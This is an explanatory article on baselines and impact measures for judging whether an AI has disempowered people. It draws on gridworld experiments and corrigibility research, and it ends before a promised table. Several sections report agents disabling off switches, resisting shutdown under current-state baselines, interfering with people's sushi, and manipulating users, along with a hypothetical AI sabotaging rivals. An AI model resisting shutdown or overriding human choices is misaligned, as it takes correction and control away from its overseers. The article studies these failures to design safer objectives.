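# Counterfactual baselines for judging whether an AI has disempowered humanity

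## Why a verdict of disempowerment needs a reference world

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means people's loss of power because of AI systems. The loss can be as small as one person gradually ceasing to check a chatbot's advice before following it, or as large as humanity no longer having a say in its own future. The larger case worries researchers most, and some count it as a catastrophe separate from extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a world in which people stay numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization.

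Disempowerment is a loss of power, so judging whether it has happened means comparing the power people have in the actual world with the power they have in a reference world, or baseline. The baseline may be the past, a present that never came about, or a future that nobody has chosen yet. Several baselines are reasonable, and they can lead to opposite verdicts about the same AI at the same time.

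### Power to and power over

Philosophers use "power" in more than one sense, and *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes the kinds an AI could take from people. One party has "power over" another to the extent that it can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the ability to undertake a broad range of actions.

Someone can have power over people without disempowering them. Bales borrows the example of an honorable basketball coach who sets the training regime and decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for the players' benefit. Bales calls power over someone domination only when it is illegitimate. People can also suffer incapacitation, when they lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, and humanity as a whole can suffer disenfranchisement, when it loses influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

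Having power over others requires that someone be dominated, but one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, for example, and the patients gain years in which to do things. So an AI's having become very powerful does not show that people have become less powerful, and finding out whether they have requires looking at the people themselves.

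"Human power" here means people's ability to achieve a range of goals they might have, if they tried, which is a form of "power to". It includes goals people don't currently have, because a prisoner who wants nothing outside the cell has still lost power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build an objective for AI systems on the same idea. They count possible goals instead of actual ones, partly because people's actual goals change and are hard to infer. At the scale of humanity, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the equivalent as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future.

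Reducing such an ability to one number, as any index of human power does, also requires deciding how much each kind of goal counts. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) compares a wealthy but housebound person with a poor but mobile one. Each can do things the other cannot, so which of them has more power depends on that decision.

### Less power than what

Bales defines power over someone as the ability to get them to do what they "wouldn't otherwise" do, and disenfranchisement as the loss of whatever influence humanity "would otherwise have". Both definitions rely on a comparison with a second world, which the word "otherwise" leaves unspecified.

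A fixed standard seems to avoid the need for a reference world. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which an observer can check by looking at the actual world alone. The paper also discusses "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, but this compares people with AIs inside one world rather than comparing two worlds. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also uses fixed standards. It calls a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions are out of line with their own values. The study used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for the potential to cause such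 distortions, and found severe potential in fewer than one in a thousand.

Standards like these describe people's condition, but not whether an AI caused it. People who never had any influence under a dictatorship would already meet Kulveit and colleagues' description on the day an AI arrived, while a population that lost half its power to an AI might keep enough not to meet it. Claiming that an AI *has disempowered* someone requires comparing their condition with a reference point. Sharma and colleagues, for example, call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it "moves a user" along their scales, which can only be measured from a starting position.

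Not every reference world is suitable. Theoretical work on AI often compares performance with the best possible outcome. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this comparison cannot separate helpful systems from harmful ones, because an AI that falls short of the best may still have helped. They instead use the value people would get if nobody deployed the AI as the baseline, and call anything below it detrimental.

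The choice of reference can change the verdict. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help one user in a small grid of walls and boxes, with a bystander present. They measured how much the bystander's moves affected what happened next, and subtracted that from the same quantity under a reference assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box alone because its user never needs that corner. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box. It would not count if the reference were an assistant that did nothing, since that assistant would also leave the box in place.

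### Five reference worlds

In the technical literature, a *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. An *action* is whatever the AI does at that moment, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, given what has happened so far. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as turning the AI off for that step.

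In a grid of boxes, the no-op (doing nothing) is one of the available moves. Elsewhere it is harder to define, as Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a robot carrying a heavy box, for which suddenly stopping would not be passive.

With these terms, the five reference worlds are:

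- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when people deployed the AI.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing since deployment.
- The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing in place of its latest action only.
- The switch-off baseline is the world as it would become if the AI stopped acting today and stayed off.
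- The no-AI baseline is the future as it would have gone with no advanced AI anywhere.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines. The switch-off baseline is close to what Naiff and Goel (2023) call future inaction in *Low-impact agency*. The no-AI baseline is easy to confuse with the inaction baseline, and in many formal models the two are the same world. Oberman, for instance, measures a person's loss against what that person could have attained with no AI adviser, in a model with only one adviser, so removing it leaves no AI. The two baselines differ once several AIs exist, because removing one leaves the others at work.

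### An invented example: the freight and grid AI

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A society hands its freight network and its power grid to a single AI. Ten years later somebody asks whether the AI has disempowered the society. Suppose that an index of human power exists, running from 0, where people can achieve none of the goals they might have, to 100, where they can achieve all of them. (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a similar scale for human agency, from 0 to 1.)

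Human power was 60 at deployment and is 50 now. If this AI had stayed idle, rival AIs would have kept advancing, and human power would now be 40. With no advanced AI anywhere, it would be 65. If the operators switched the AI off today, it would fall to 20, because few people still know how to run either network by hand.

| Reference world | Human power there | Actual power (50) minus reference | What the figure means |
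|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | 60 | −10 | People have less power than they had ten years ago |
| Inaction | 40 | +10 | People have more power than if this AI had stayed idle |
| No-AI | 65 | −15 | People have less power than if nobody had built advanced AI |
| Switch-off | 20 | +30 | People have more power than they would after a shutdown |

All four statements are true at once. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the AI disempowered the society, because they are asking different questions. A citizen who remembers how things used to be would use the 60. A court deciding what this particular AI is responsible for would use the 40. Someone asking whether developing AI at all was a mistake would use the 65, and a minister who can switch the AI off would use the 20.

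The stepwise baseline has no row because it gives no single figure or overall verdict for the decade. It compares each decision to route a train or electricity with doing nothing at that moment, which produces an enormous number of small differences over ten years.

The switch-off row compares two futures, and its +30 assumes that human power would stay at 50 if the AI kept running. The row also doesn't show why human power would be as low as 20 after a switch-off. Perhaps people stopped learning to run the grid because the AI ran it for them. In that case, the +30, the most favorable figure in the table, is partly a result of the AI's own presence.

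### Judging an AI and instructing one

An outside judge can use a baseline to reach a verdict on what an AI has done. A baseline can also be part of the AI's own objective, the quantity it tries to maximize. Even if the calculation is the same in both cases, a baseline that is harmless when a judge uses it can be dangerous in the AI's objective.

A judge who picks a poor baseline reaches a poor verdict, but the AI's conduct is already fixed, and another judge can redo the calculation with a different reference world or report several side by side. A poor baseline can do more harm in an AI's objective, because the AI will act on whatever the baseline rewards. Suppose the objective of the freight and grid AI included the gap between 50 and 20. The AI could widen the gap by raising the 50, but it could do so equally well by lowering the 20, which would improve its score while leaving people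 more helpless.

Yang and colleagues used a measure of power both to judge assistants and to train them. In their main experiments, they measured the bystander's power only after training and found disempowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and which objective it had. In a preliminary follow-up, they trained assistants to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's power, and looked at 106 layouts in which the original kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's power in 52 percent of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, and the user received a lower reward. This objective included the measure of power but not the random assistant, which served only as a baseline for judging. The experiment therefore shows that putting a measure into an objective changes behavior,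 but it does not test the effect of including a baseline.

In practice, judging an AI and setting its objective can overlap. When developers train an AI on a judge's verdicts, those verdicts become part of its objective, along with whatever baseline the judge used.

### Where the question came from

The problem of choosing a baseline is older than most of the writing on disempowerment. It comes from attempts to build AIs that do a task without disturbing everything else. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) worried that a powerful AI with a harmless-sounding goal might shut down the internet to filter spam, or kill a patient to eliminate a cancer. Listing every forbidden side effect seemed hopeless, so they proposed penalizing the AI for having a large impact of any kind. To define low impact, they wrote, "we first will need a baseline for comparison",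 and they chose the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on.

Amodei and colleagues reached the same difficulty with the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward depends only on moving a box. They noted that penalizing any change from the initial state would make the robot resist changes caused by people and nature, and suggested comparing its behavior with that of a very passive policy instead. By the time of Naiff and Goel's review, the task had three parts: choosing a default world, choosing a measure of the difference from it, and predicting what an action will do.

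In the AXRP interview, Krakovna described this research as a minimalistic kind of value alignment. Human values are complicated and hard to specify fully, but it might be easier to capture a general rule about what people do not want. "Do not disempower humanity" appeals for the same reason, since developers would not need to decide what people should do with their power, only that people keep it. Krakovna also doubted that a useful measure of impact could leave out human preferences altogether. Choosing a baseline is one place where those preferences enter. The freight and grid AI has kept the rule by ten points under the inaction baseline but broken it by ten points under the starting-state baseline, and developers could not determine which baseline they should have specified by measuring human power more accurately.

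## Writing the comparison as a test

A test of disempowerment needs both a reference world, or baseline, and a deviation measure. The deviation measure is a rule that turns the many differences between the reference world and the actual one into a number. Krakovna and colleagues showed that developers can choose this measure separately from the baseline, and that a poor choice of either can make an AI behave badly.

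### Task reward minus a penalty

The AI in most of this research is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Krakovna and colleagues put the comparison into the agent's reward as a penalty:

total reward = r(s, a) − β · d(x; b)

The first term, r(s, a), is the task reward for taking action a in state s, such as the points for delivering a box. The action leads to a new state, x. The baseline state, b, is the state of the reference world at the same moment, and the deviation measure, d, is larger the more x differs from b. The weight β (beta) is the number of points subtracted for each unit of deviation. An agent with a β of 10 will accept a deviation of 2 if it brings more than 20 extra points of task reward.

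A penalty for deviating from the baseline, unlike a ban, still lets the agent cause the effects its task requires. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent whose shortest path across a room would break a vase with an agent that has to make an omelette. The first can walk around the vase and lose only a little time, so a modest penalty is enough to make it do so. The second has to break eggs, and the large reward for the omelette outweighs the same penalty. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette regardless of the reward.

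A penalty is less reassuring when it protects human power, because for any finite β, a large enough task reward will make it worthwhile for the agent to disempower people. An outside judge avoids this problem because judging requires only d and a threshold for how much deviation is too much, not a task reward or β.

### Three ways to measure the difference

The simplest of the three measures, unreachability, depends on how easily the agent could get from the actual state back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues first define the reachability of a state y from a state x:

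R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes distant states count for less. With a γ of 0.99, a state exactly ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. With a γ of 1, the number of steps stops mattering, and R is the best available probability of ever arriving. Unreachability is then:

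d(x; b) = 1 − R(x; b)

Relative reachability takes every other state into account too:

d(x; b) = the average, over all states y, of max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

For each state the world could be in, this formula compares how easily the agent could reach that state from the baseline with how easily the agent can reach it now. The score counts only the states that have become harder to reach. In a world of ten states that are all fully reachable from the baseline, an action that makes three of them unreachable scores 0.3.

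Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. They write each goal as a reward function, which assigns a score to whatever happens. The attainable utility of a goal g from a state x, written V(x, g), is the best expected total score for g that the agent can get from there. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation, the measure is:

d(x; b) = the average, over a chosen set of goals g, of |V(b, g) − V(x, g)|

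The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not its direction. Of the three measures, attainable utility is closest to the idea of human power as the ability to achieve a range of possible goals, but V here describes what the AI could achieve, not what people could.

### The gridworld experiments

In the 2019 version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested the three measures in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. They combined each measure with the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines. They also varied the discounting and whether gains counted as well as losses.

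The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring. It trained for 9,000 episodes while exploring less and less, then ran for 1,000 more without exploring. A perfect model of the grid supplied the results of the no-op (doing nothing), so the agent never had to estimate its baseline.

Each grid also had a performance score, hidden from the agent, that reflected what the designers wanted, including safety. For every penalty on every grid, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best hidden score. They averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds and rescaled them so that 1 stood for the desired behavior and 0 for the unsafe one.

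This procedure judges each measure at the best weight the researchers tried, so a measure fails only if it failed at every one of those weights. Outside a gridworld, developers have no hidden score to consult, so they might not find the weight at which a measure succeeded.

In the grid called Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right and can push it back from there. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move.

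With unreachability as the measure, the agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines and scored 0, the same as an agent with no penalty. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the longer path under all three and scored close to 1.

Unreachability fails because it doesn't measure the size of a loss. Even after pushing the box to the right, the agent cannot restore the original scene exactly, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both paths get the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent has no reason to take the longer one. Relative reachability gives the shorter path a larger penalty because once the box is in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

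A test of disempowerment could easily make the same mistake. The answer to "Could people get back to exactly where they were?" is no both for a society that has forgotten one craft and for a society that can no longer govern itself. Changing the baseline would not fix this, so anyone judging disempowerment needs a measure that increases with the size of the loss.

### Counting losses only, or every change

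As originally defined, relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility also counts gains, though both measures can be defined either way. Counting only losses seems the obvious choice for a test of disempowerment, since people who have gained power have not been disempowered. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a stepwise baseline and penalizes only actions that make the environment worse.

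An experiment with an off switch shows how loss-only measures can go wrong. Krakovna and colleagues used a grid in which the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent first disables the switch. Under the inaction baseline, agents with loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents with versions that counted every change left it alone.

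Turner and colleagues explain why. In the baseline, the agent does nothing, someone switches it off, and it can then achieve nothing. An agent that disables the switch can achieve far more. It has lost nothing relative to the baseline, so a loss-only penalty stays at zero. An all-change penalty also counts the large gain in ability, so the agent avoids disabling the switch.

Turner and colleagues also found that an agent using a loss-only version of their method disabled an off switch, while one using the all-change version with a stepwise baseline did not. The two papers' results differ for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' agents all left the switch alone with that baseline, probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it, even though its measure counted every change. They attribute this to how their calculation handled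 delayed effects.

The result also depends on what being switched off involves. Krakovna and colleagues report that it does not hold in another grid, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of having its episode end. So loss-only measures do not always lead an agent to resist shutdown, but they can whenever shutdown is part of the baseline and removes most of the agent's abilities.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing all change can hinder desirable change more than penalizing only losses. Under the all-change penalty, an AI that doubled what people could do would be penalized as much as one that took the same amount away.

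### Averaging over goals, or protecting each one

The next choice is how to combine the figures for different goals. Suppose that people might want to travel, stay healthy, learn a trade or change their government, and that in the reference world their ability to do each of these is 60 out of 100. One AI leaves them with 90, 90, 50 and 10 respectively. Another leaves them with 90 for all four.

| Measure | Abilities of 90, 90, 50, 10 | Abilities of 90, 90, 90, 90 |
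|---|---|---|
| Change in the average | 0 | +30 |
| Average loss, ignoring gains | 15 | 0 |
| Average change in either direction | 30 | 30 |
| Goals below the reference of 60 | 2 | 0 |

The average shows no change under the first AI, although people have almost no way left to change their government. The all-change score is 30 for both AIs, so it cannot distinguish the AI that helped with everything from the AI that took most of people's political power. The loss-only score does distinguish them, but it gives the first AI 15, the same score an AI would get for lowering all four abilities to 45. Many people would consider that even loss a different and perhaps milder outcome.

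Under the stricter rule in the last row, the AI fails if it leaves even one goal below the reference. This is the idea behind non-obstruction, which requires that switching the AI on not lower people's attainable utility for any goal in a chosen set. The first AI fails on two goals, learning a trade and changing the government.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over the future. Empowerment is a single total, so it can stay the same when an agent loses access to one state and gains access to another. If the agent destroyed a dish of sushi and put a vase in its place, a penalty on lost empowerment might be zero.

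Some ways of adding up goals go further and count such a trade as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham first estimate a person's chance of attaining each possible goal, discounted for delay. They then apply an exponent greater than 1 (they suggest 2) to each chance, add up the results and take the logarithm. Shifting ability from a goal that is hard for the person to attain to one that is already easier therefore increases the person's measured power. Their reason is that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can only choose between two coin tosses.

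If we treat the figures in the example as chances, the sum of their squares is 1.44 in the reference world (four times 0.36) and 1.88 under the first AI (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.25 + 0.01). By this measure, the first AI has empowered people, even though it nearly abolished their ability to change their government.

Heitzig and Potham are much more protective when they add up power across people. Shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, and some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. A developer who wanted the same protection for particular goals, such as taking part in government, would have to add it separately.

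### The AI's ability, or people's

Both papers measured the AI's own ability. In attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, the agent estimates how well it could do on each of a set of extra goals after the action it is considering and after the no-op. It adds up the absolute differences and divides by the total it could achieve after the no-op, so that the goals' scoring units don't matter. It then multiplies the result by a weight and subtracts that from the task reward.

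The purpose was to keep mistakes correctable. Developers often give an AI the wrong task, notice, and replace it, but the correction comes too late if the AI has already broken something required for the right task. An AI that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one. Turner and colleagues drew the extra goals at random, using 30 by default, and found that as few as five were enough. They take this as evidence that abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.

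Because this method needs no information about people, it can miss what happens to them. Heitzig and Potham object that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure what an action rules out for the agent, not what people can do. Suppose the freight and grid AI deletes the manuals that human operators would need to run the grid, after storing a private copy. The operators lose their ability to run the grid, but the AI keeps its own, so the penalty may be close to zero. Teaching the operators to run the grid by hand would also barely change the AI's score.

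Measuring people's ability would also change the off-switch problem, because disabling the switch increases the AI's ability but removes people's ability to stop it. If stopping the AI matters for some of the goals in the set, this would count as a loss. Developers could then count only losses without rewarding the AI for resisting shutdown. Neither Krakovna and colleagues nor Turner and colleagues tested this, because they measured only the agent's ability.

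People's ability is hard to measure because it depends on what they would do. Heitzig and Potham's measure requires a model of how a person would pursue each goal, including their mistakes and their expectations about others. A more accurate model gives a more useful answer, because an option that nobody knows about or has the skill to use adds little to anyone's power. With a bad model, the measure might include abilities people don't have.

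AI-centered measures remain in use despite these limits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an extended form of attainable utility preservation as one of five parts of an agent's objective. Deference to people and access to the off switch are separate parts, so the design does not rely on the impact penalty to protect them. The weights are also far enough apart that a gain on a lower-ranked part cannot make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one, as it could under a penalty with a single β.

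### Non-obstruction

Turner proposed non-obstruction in 2020 to explain why people would want an AI to be corrigible, which means that it lets them correct it or shut it down and does not manipulate them. The definition begins with a set S of goals that people might have. For each goal P in S, pol(P) is the policy people would follow if P were their goal, and π is the policy the AI follows. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if, for every P in S:

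V(P; on, pol(P), π) ≥ V(P; off, pol(P), π)

V is the expected value people get for goal P when they follow pol(P). The left side starts with the AI switched on and the right side with it left off, although people disagree about what "off" should mean when other AIs exist. The definition is based on people's ability, counts only losses, and protects each goal in the set separately.

Protecting every goal removes the need to decide how much each one matters, because if no goal in the set has lost value, no weighted average of them can have fallen. The test is also strict. An AI that took control of the world to carry out everyone's present wishes perfectly would still fail, because it would obstruct most of the other goals people might later adopt.

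This strictness can rule out help that people would want. Suppose people have not yet worked out which of two goals is really theirs, and an AI knows of a plan that would be much better for one and 1 percent worse for the other. Most people would want to hear about the plan, but telling them could make the AI count as obstructive. Allowing a small tolerance solves this case but requires choosing a threshold.

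The definition also relies on pol(P) being realistic. If pol(P) overstates people's competence, an AI could pass the test by leaving them opportunities they would fail to use.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned non-obstruction into a theorem about shutdown. In their model, the AI makes a first decision, a human chooses whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI makes a second decision, which may or may not follow the request. They call the AI non-obstructive if, for each goal in a set, the human's expected utility is at least as high as it would be if the AI shut down. The human's behavior can vary with the goal.

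An AI is *obedient* if it is certain to shut down whenever the human asks. A human is *vigilant* if they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the AI continue would be worse for them than stopping it. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures that the human is vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of goals and behavior that leaves the human vigilant.

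A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and an obedient AI then shuts down, so the human never expects to do worse than under shutdown. Conversely, if an AI might disobey or undermine the human's vigilance, Carey and Everitt construct a goal for which either failure is arbitrarily bad, so the AI obstructs that goal.

The theorem replaces a comparison across a huge set of hypothetical goals with two conditions on how the AI and the human interact, but these conditions are still hard to meet. Vigilance must hold with certainty, and its definition refers to the human's true utility function, which developers do not know. Carey and Everitt point out that if developers did know it, they could build an AI to maximize it and would have much less need for instructions.

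Knowing what people want is not enough for non-obstruction either. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's request and then does the opposite of what the user asks, so it shuts down exactly when the user's values call for it. This serves the user's original goals. But for a user who only wants the chatbot to obey, the expected utility is −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot shut down, so the chatbot is obstructive.

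In this model, an AI can pass the non-obstruction test by making itself indispensable. The baseline is a shutdown after the AI's first decision, so it already includes any harm that decision did to people's ability to cope without the AI. Turner's baseline excludes such harm because people never switched the AI on. Carey and Everitt close the loophole with a third condition, *caution*, which requires that shutting the AI down never leaves the human with an expected utility below a neutral level of zero. They prove that an AI meeting all three conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least zero.

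## Comparing with the world at deployment, and the incentive to intervene

The starting state is the only one of the five reference worlds that has ever existed. A government could measure human power on the day it deployed an AI, publish the figure, and compare later measurements with it. The other baselines are predictions about worlds nobody has seen, so honest experts can disagree about them. The starting-state figure also stays fixed. The freight and grid AI could lower the switch-off figure of 20, but it cannot change the 60 that people had when it was deployed.

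Turner and colleagues call the starting state an obvious candidate for the baseline, but note that it assumes the world is already arranged to suit people's goals. If people have put their vases where they want them, an AI that leaves everything in place is probably doing what they want. This works well as long as only the AI changes the world. But clocks tick and people eat their food, and an AI penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to prevent both.

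### The sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*, where an AI stays close to its baseline by preventing changes it did not cause. They tested for it in another of their 2019 gridworlds, called Sushi. After each of the agent's actions, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, toward a hungry person at the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Getting there takes the same number of steps whether the agent leaves the sushi alone or pushes it off the belt on the way, so the task gives the agent no reason to touch the dish.

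With no penalty, the agent usually left the sushi alone and scored 0.8 out of 1. With the starting-state baseline and either the relative reachability or attainable utility measure, it took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. At the start, the agent can reach many states that contain an intact dish of sushi, but it can reach none of them once the person has eaten the sushi. Taking the dish away avoids that loss. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, the agent scored close to 1 under every penalty, because the person eats the sushi in those reference worlds too. Counting only losses instead of every change made little difference.

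Unreachability did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, as in the Box grid.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid where a pallet is moving toward a person. Of the seven agents they compared, only the one with the starting-state baseline went out of its way to stop the pallet.

Both teams counted interference as a failure, which it is in these grids. But people would sometimes want a robot to interfere, and the same incentive would lead it to catch a child falling from a window. The starting-state baseline does not distinguish the child from the sushi, because both are about to leave the state they were in.

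### An AI that must get back to 60

Human power has fallen from 60 to 50 with the freight and grid AI running. It would have fallen to 40 if the AI had stayed idle, so the AI has prevented half of a 20-point loss. If its objective compared human power with the level of 60 at deployment, the AI would still be penalized for the missing 10 points, and it could avoid the penalty only by restoring them.

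The AI receives the same penalty no matter who or what took the points away. If rival AIs took them, this AI has a reason to sabotage its rivals. If a drought emptied the reservoirs, it has a reason to build dams. If voters closed a railway through a nature reserve, knowing that some journeys would become impossible, it has a reason to reopen the line. People often give up abilities on purpose, by signing treaties, banning weapons or having children. An AI held to 60 would have a reason to resist all such changes, and a more capable AI could reverse more of them.

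A fixed figure also goes out of date. Suppose human power would have risen to 90 over the next fifty years without any AI. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize an AI that held people down at 60, and a measure that counts every change would penalize the AI for letting them rise.

A judge who uses the starting state prevents nothing, but might blame this AI for ten points that it did not take.

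### Comparing with the current state

One way to keep the reference up to date is to compare the result of each action with the world just before that action. A commenter suggested this under Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). Turner replied that he liked the idea a lot, but that it led to "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives".

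Suppose an agent could currently score an average of 100 on its set of goals, and someone comes to switch it off. If the agent lets them, its attainable utility drops to 0 and it is penalized for the whole difference. If it stops them, its attainable utility stays near 100 and the penalty is almost zero. The commenter had expected accepting shutdown to have the least impact, which is true when the baseline is a world where the agent does nothing, because the shutdown happens in that world too. But when the baseline is the current state, the agent is still running in it, so the shutdown counts as a large change. Counting every change stopped agents from disabling the off switch under the inaction baseline, but it doesn't help here because the shutdown is the change being penalized.

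Measuring people's power instead of the AI's would remove this incentive only if people could manage without the AI. In the example, switching the AI off would lower human power from 50 to 20. An AI judged against the current state would count its own shutdown as a 30-point loss and have a reason to prevent it.

Heitzig and Potham mention both versions as possible constraints on an AI, requiring either that long-term human power not decrease over time or that it not fall below its starting level. They adopt neither, and warn that such a constraint might be impossible to satisfy. After an unforeseen earthquake, for example, every action open to the AI might leave people with less power than they had the day before.

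### Today's institutions as a standard

Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment often implicitly take the present as their reference world. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, measure losses against today's societal systems, which they claim are fairly well aligned with people, in that they broadly produce outcomes people prefer. The conference version of their paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argues that AI could weaken explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, as well as the influence people have simply because the economy, culture and the state cannot function without them.

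Other papers also take the present as their baseline. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes institutions that "slowly cease to serve human interests", which is possible only if they serve those interests today. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that selective outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. People's capacities then atrophy until they can no longer contest what the AI decides. This account also assumes that people have working capacities today.

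Today's institutions are a doubtful standard, however. Political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded in 2014 that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or organized interests, the citizens generally lose. Human abilities may also have been declining before people handed much over to AI. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of US adults in the lowest literacy band rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023.

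Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by saying that they do not consider today's systems just or fully responsive to people, and argue only that AI threatens whatever alignment those systems have with people. That is enough to establish a loss, since people can lose influence they held under bad institutions. But if people's influence was already declining, some of the drop after deployment would have happened anyway, and comparing with the day of deployment would mean attributing the whole drop to AI.

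An AI should not necessarily defend the present arrangement. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Kulveit's coauthor David Duvenaud, points out that for most of history ordinary people had almost no control over their governments. An AI deployed in 1700 with a starting-state baseline would have judged later changes against absolute monarchy. If its measure protected each person separately, it would have had a reason to oppose democracy, because democracy reduced the power of kings.

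A single index of human power can hide this problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its score for human agency does not show how influence is distributed among people, and that any such assessment involves judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

In the discussion under the 2020 post, Krakovna explained that a baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is to filter out effects the agent did not cause. By that standard, the starting state is a poor baseline even where institutions are excellent, because the world would have changed by default.

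### Rewarding future options

A method published the same year shows how much difference the default makes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reasoned that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. If it breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. They therefore gave the agent a bonus for remaining able to carry out future tasks:

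bonus(s) = β · D(s) · the average, over all possible future tasks i, of V(s, i)

Each future task is to reach a particular state of the world, and every state is equally likely to be the target. V(s, i) is the reachability of target i from the current state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. As before, β is a weight and γ is a discount factor.

This bonus rewards the agent for having options, without comparing them to those in a reference world, so the agent gains by stopping anything that would remove options, such as a person eating lunch. The paper gives an example with two states, A and B. By default the world moves from A to B and can never return, but the agent can keep it in A, from which both states remain reachable. Keeping it in A earns the larger bonus unless B is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as A to be the next target. If γ is 0.99, B would have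 to be at least 100 times as likely.

Krakovna and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formal test for interference. The designer chooses a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and sets the task reward to zero so that the bonus is the agent's only reward. If some other policy then earns more than the baseline, the bonus creates an incentive to interfere.

To remove the incentive, they added an imaginary second agent. It follows the baseline policy from the beginning, for as many steps as the real agent has taken, and arrives in a state b. Both agents then attempt the same future task, and the real one collects its reward only when both have reached the target. In a deterministic world, where chance plays no part, this amounts to replacing V(s, i) with the smaller of two numbers:

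min(V(s, i), V(b, i))

Suppose a future task requires intact sushi. By default the person eats it, so V(b, i) is 0 and the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi. If the task instead requires an intact vase, which survives by default, V(b, i) might be 0.95, and an agent that breaks the vase loses all of that. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in a deterministic world no policy can earn a larger filtered bonus than the baseline policy.

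They then tested the method in four kinds of grid. In this version of Sushi, the agent must take a longer route to interfere. The Vase grid has a vase on the shortest path, Box is the grid with the corner, and in Soko-coin the agent must collect coins that lie behind boxes. This time the researchers set β without a hidden safety score, choosing the highest value at which the agent still completed its task. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode for agents that calculated the bonus exactly.

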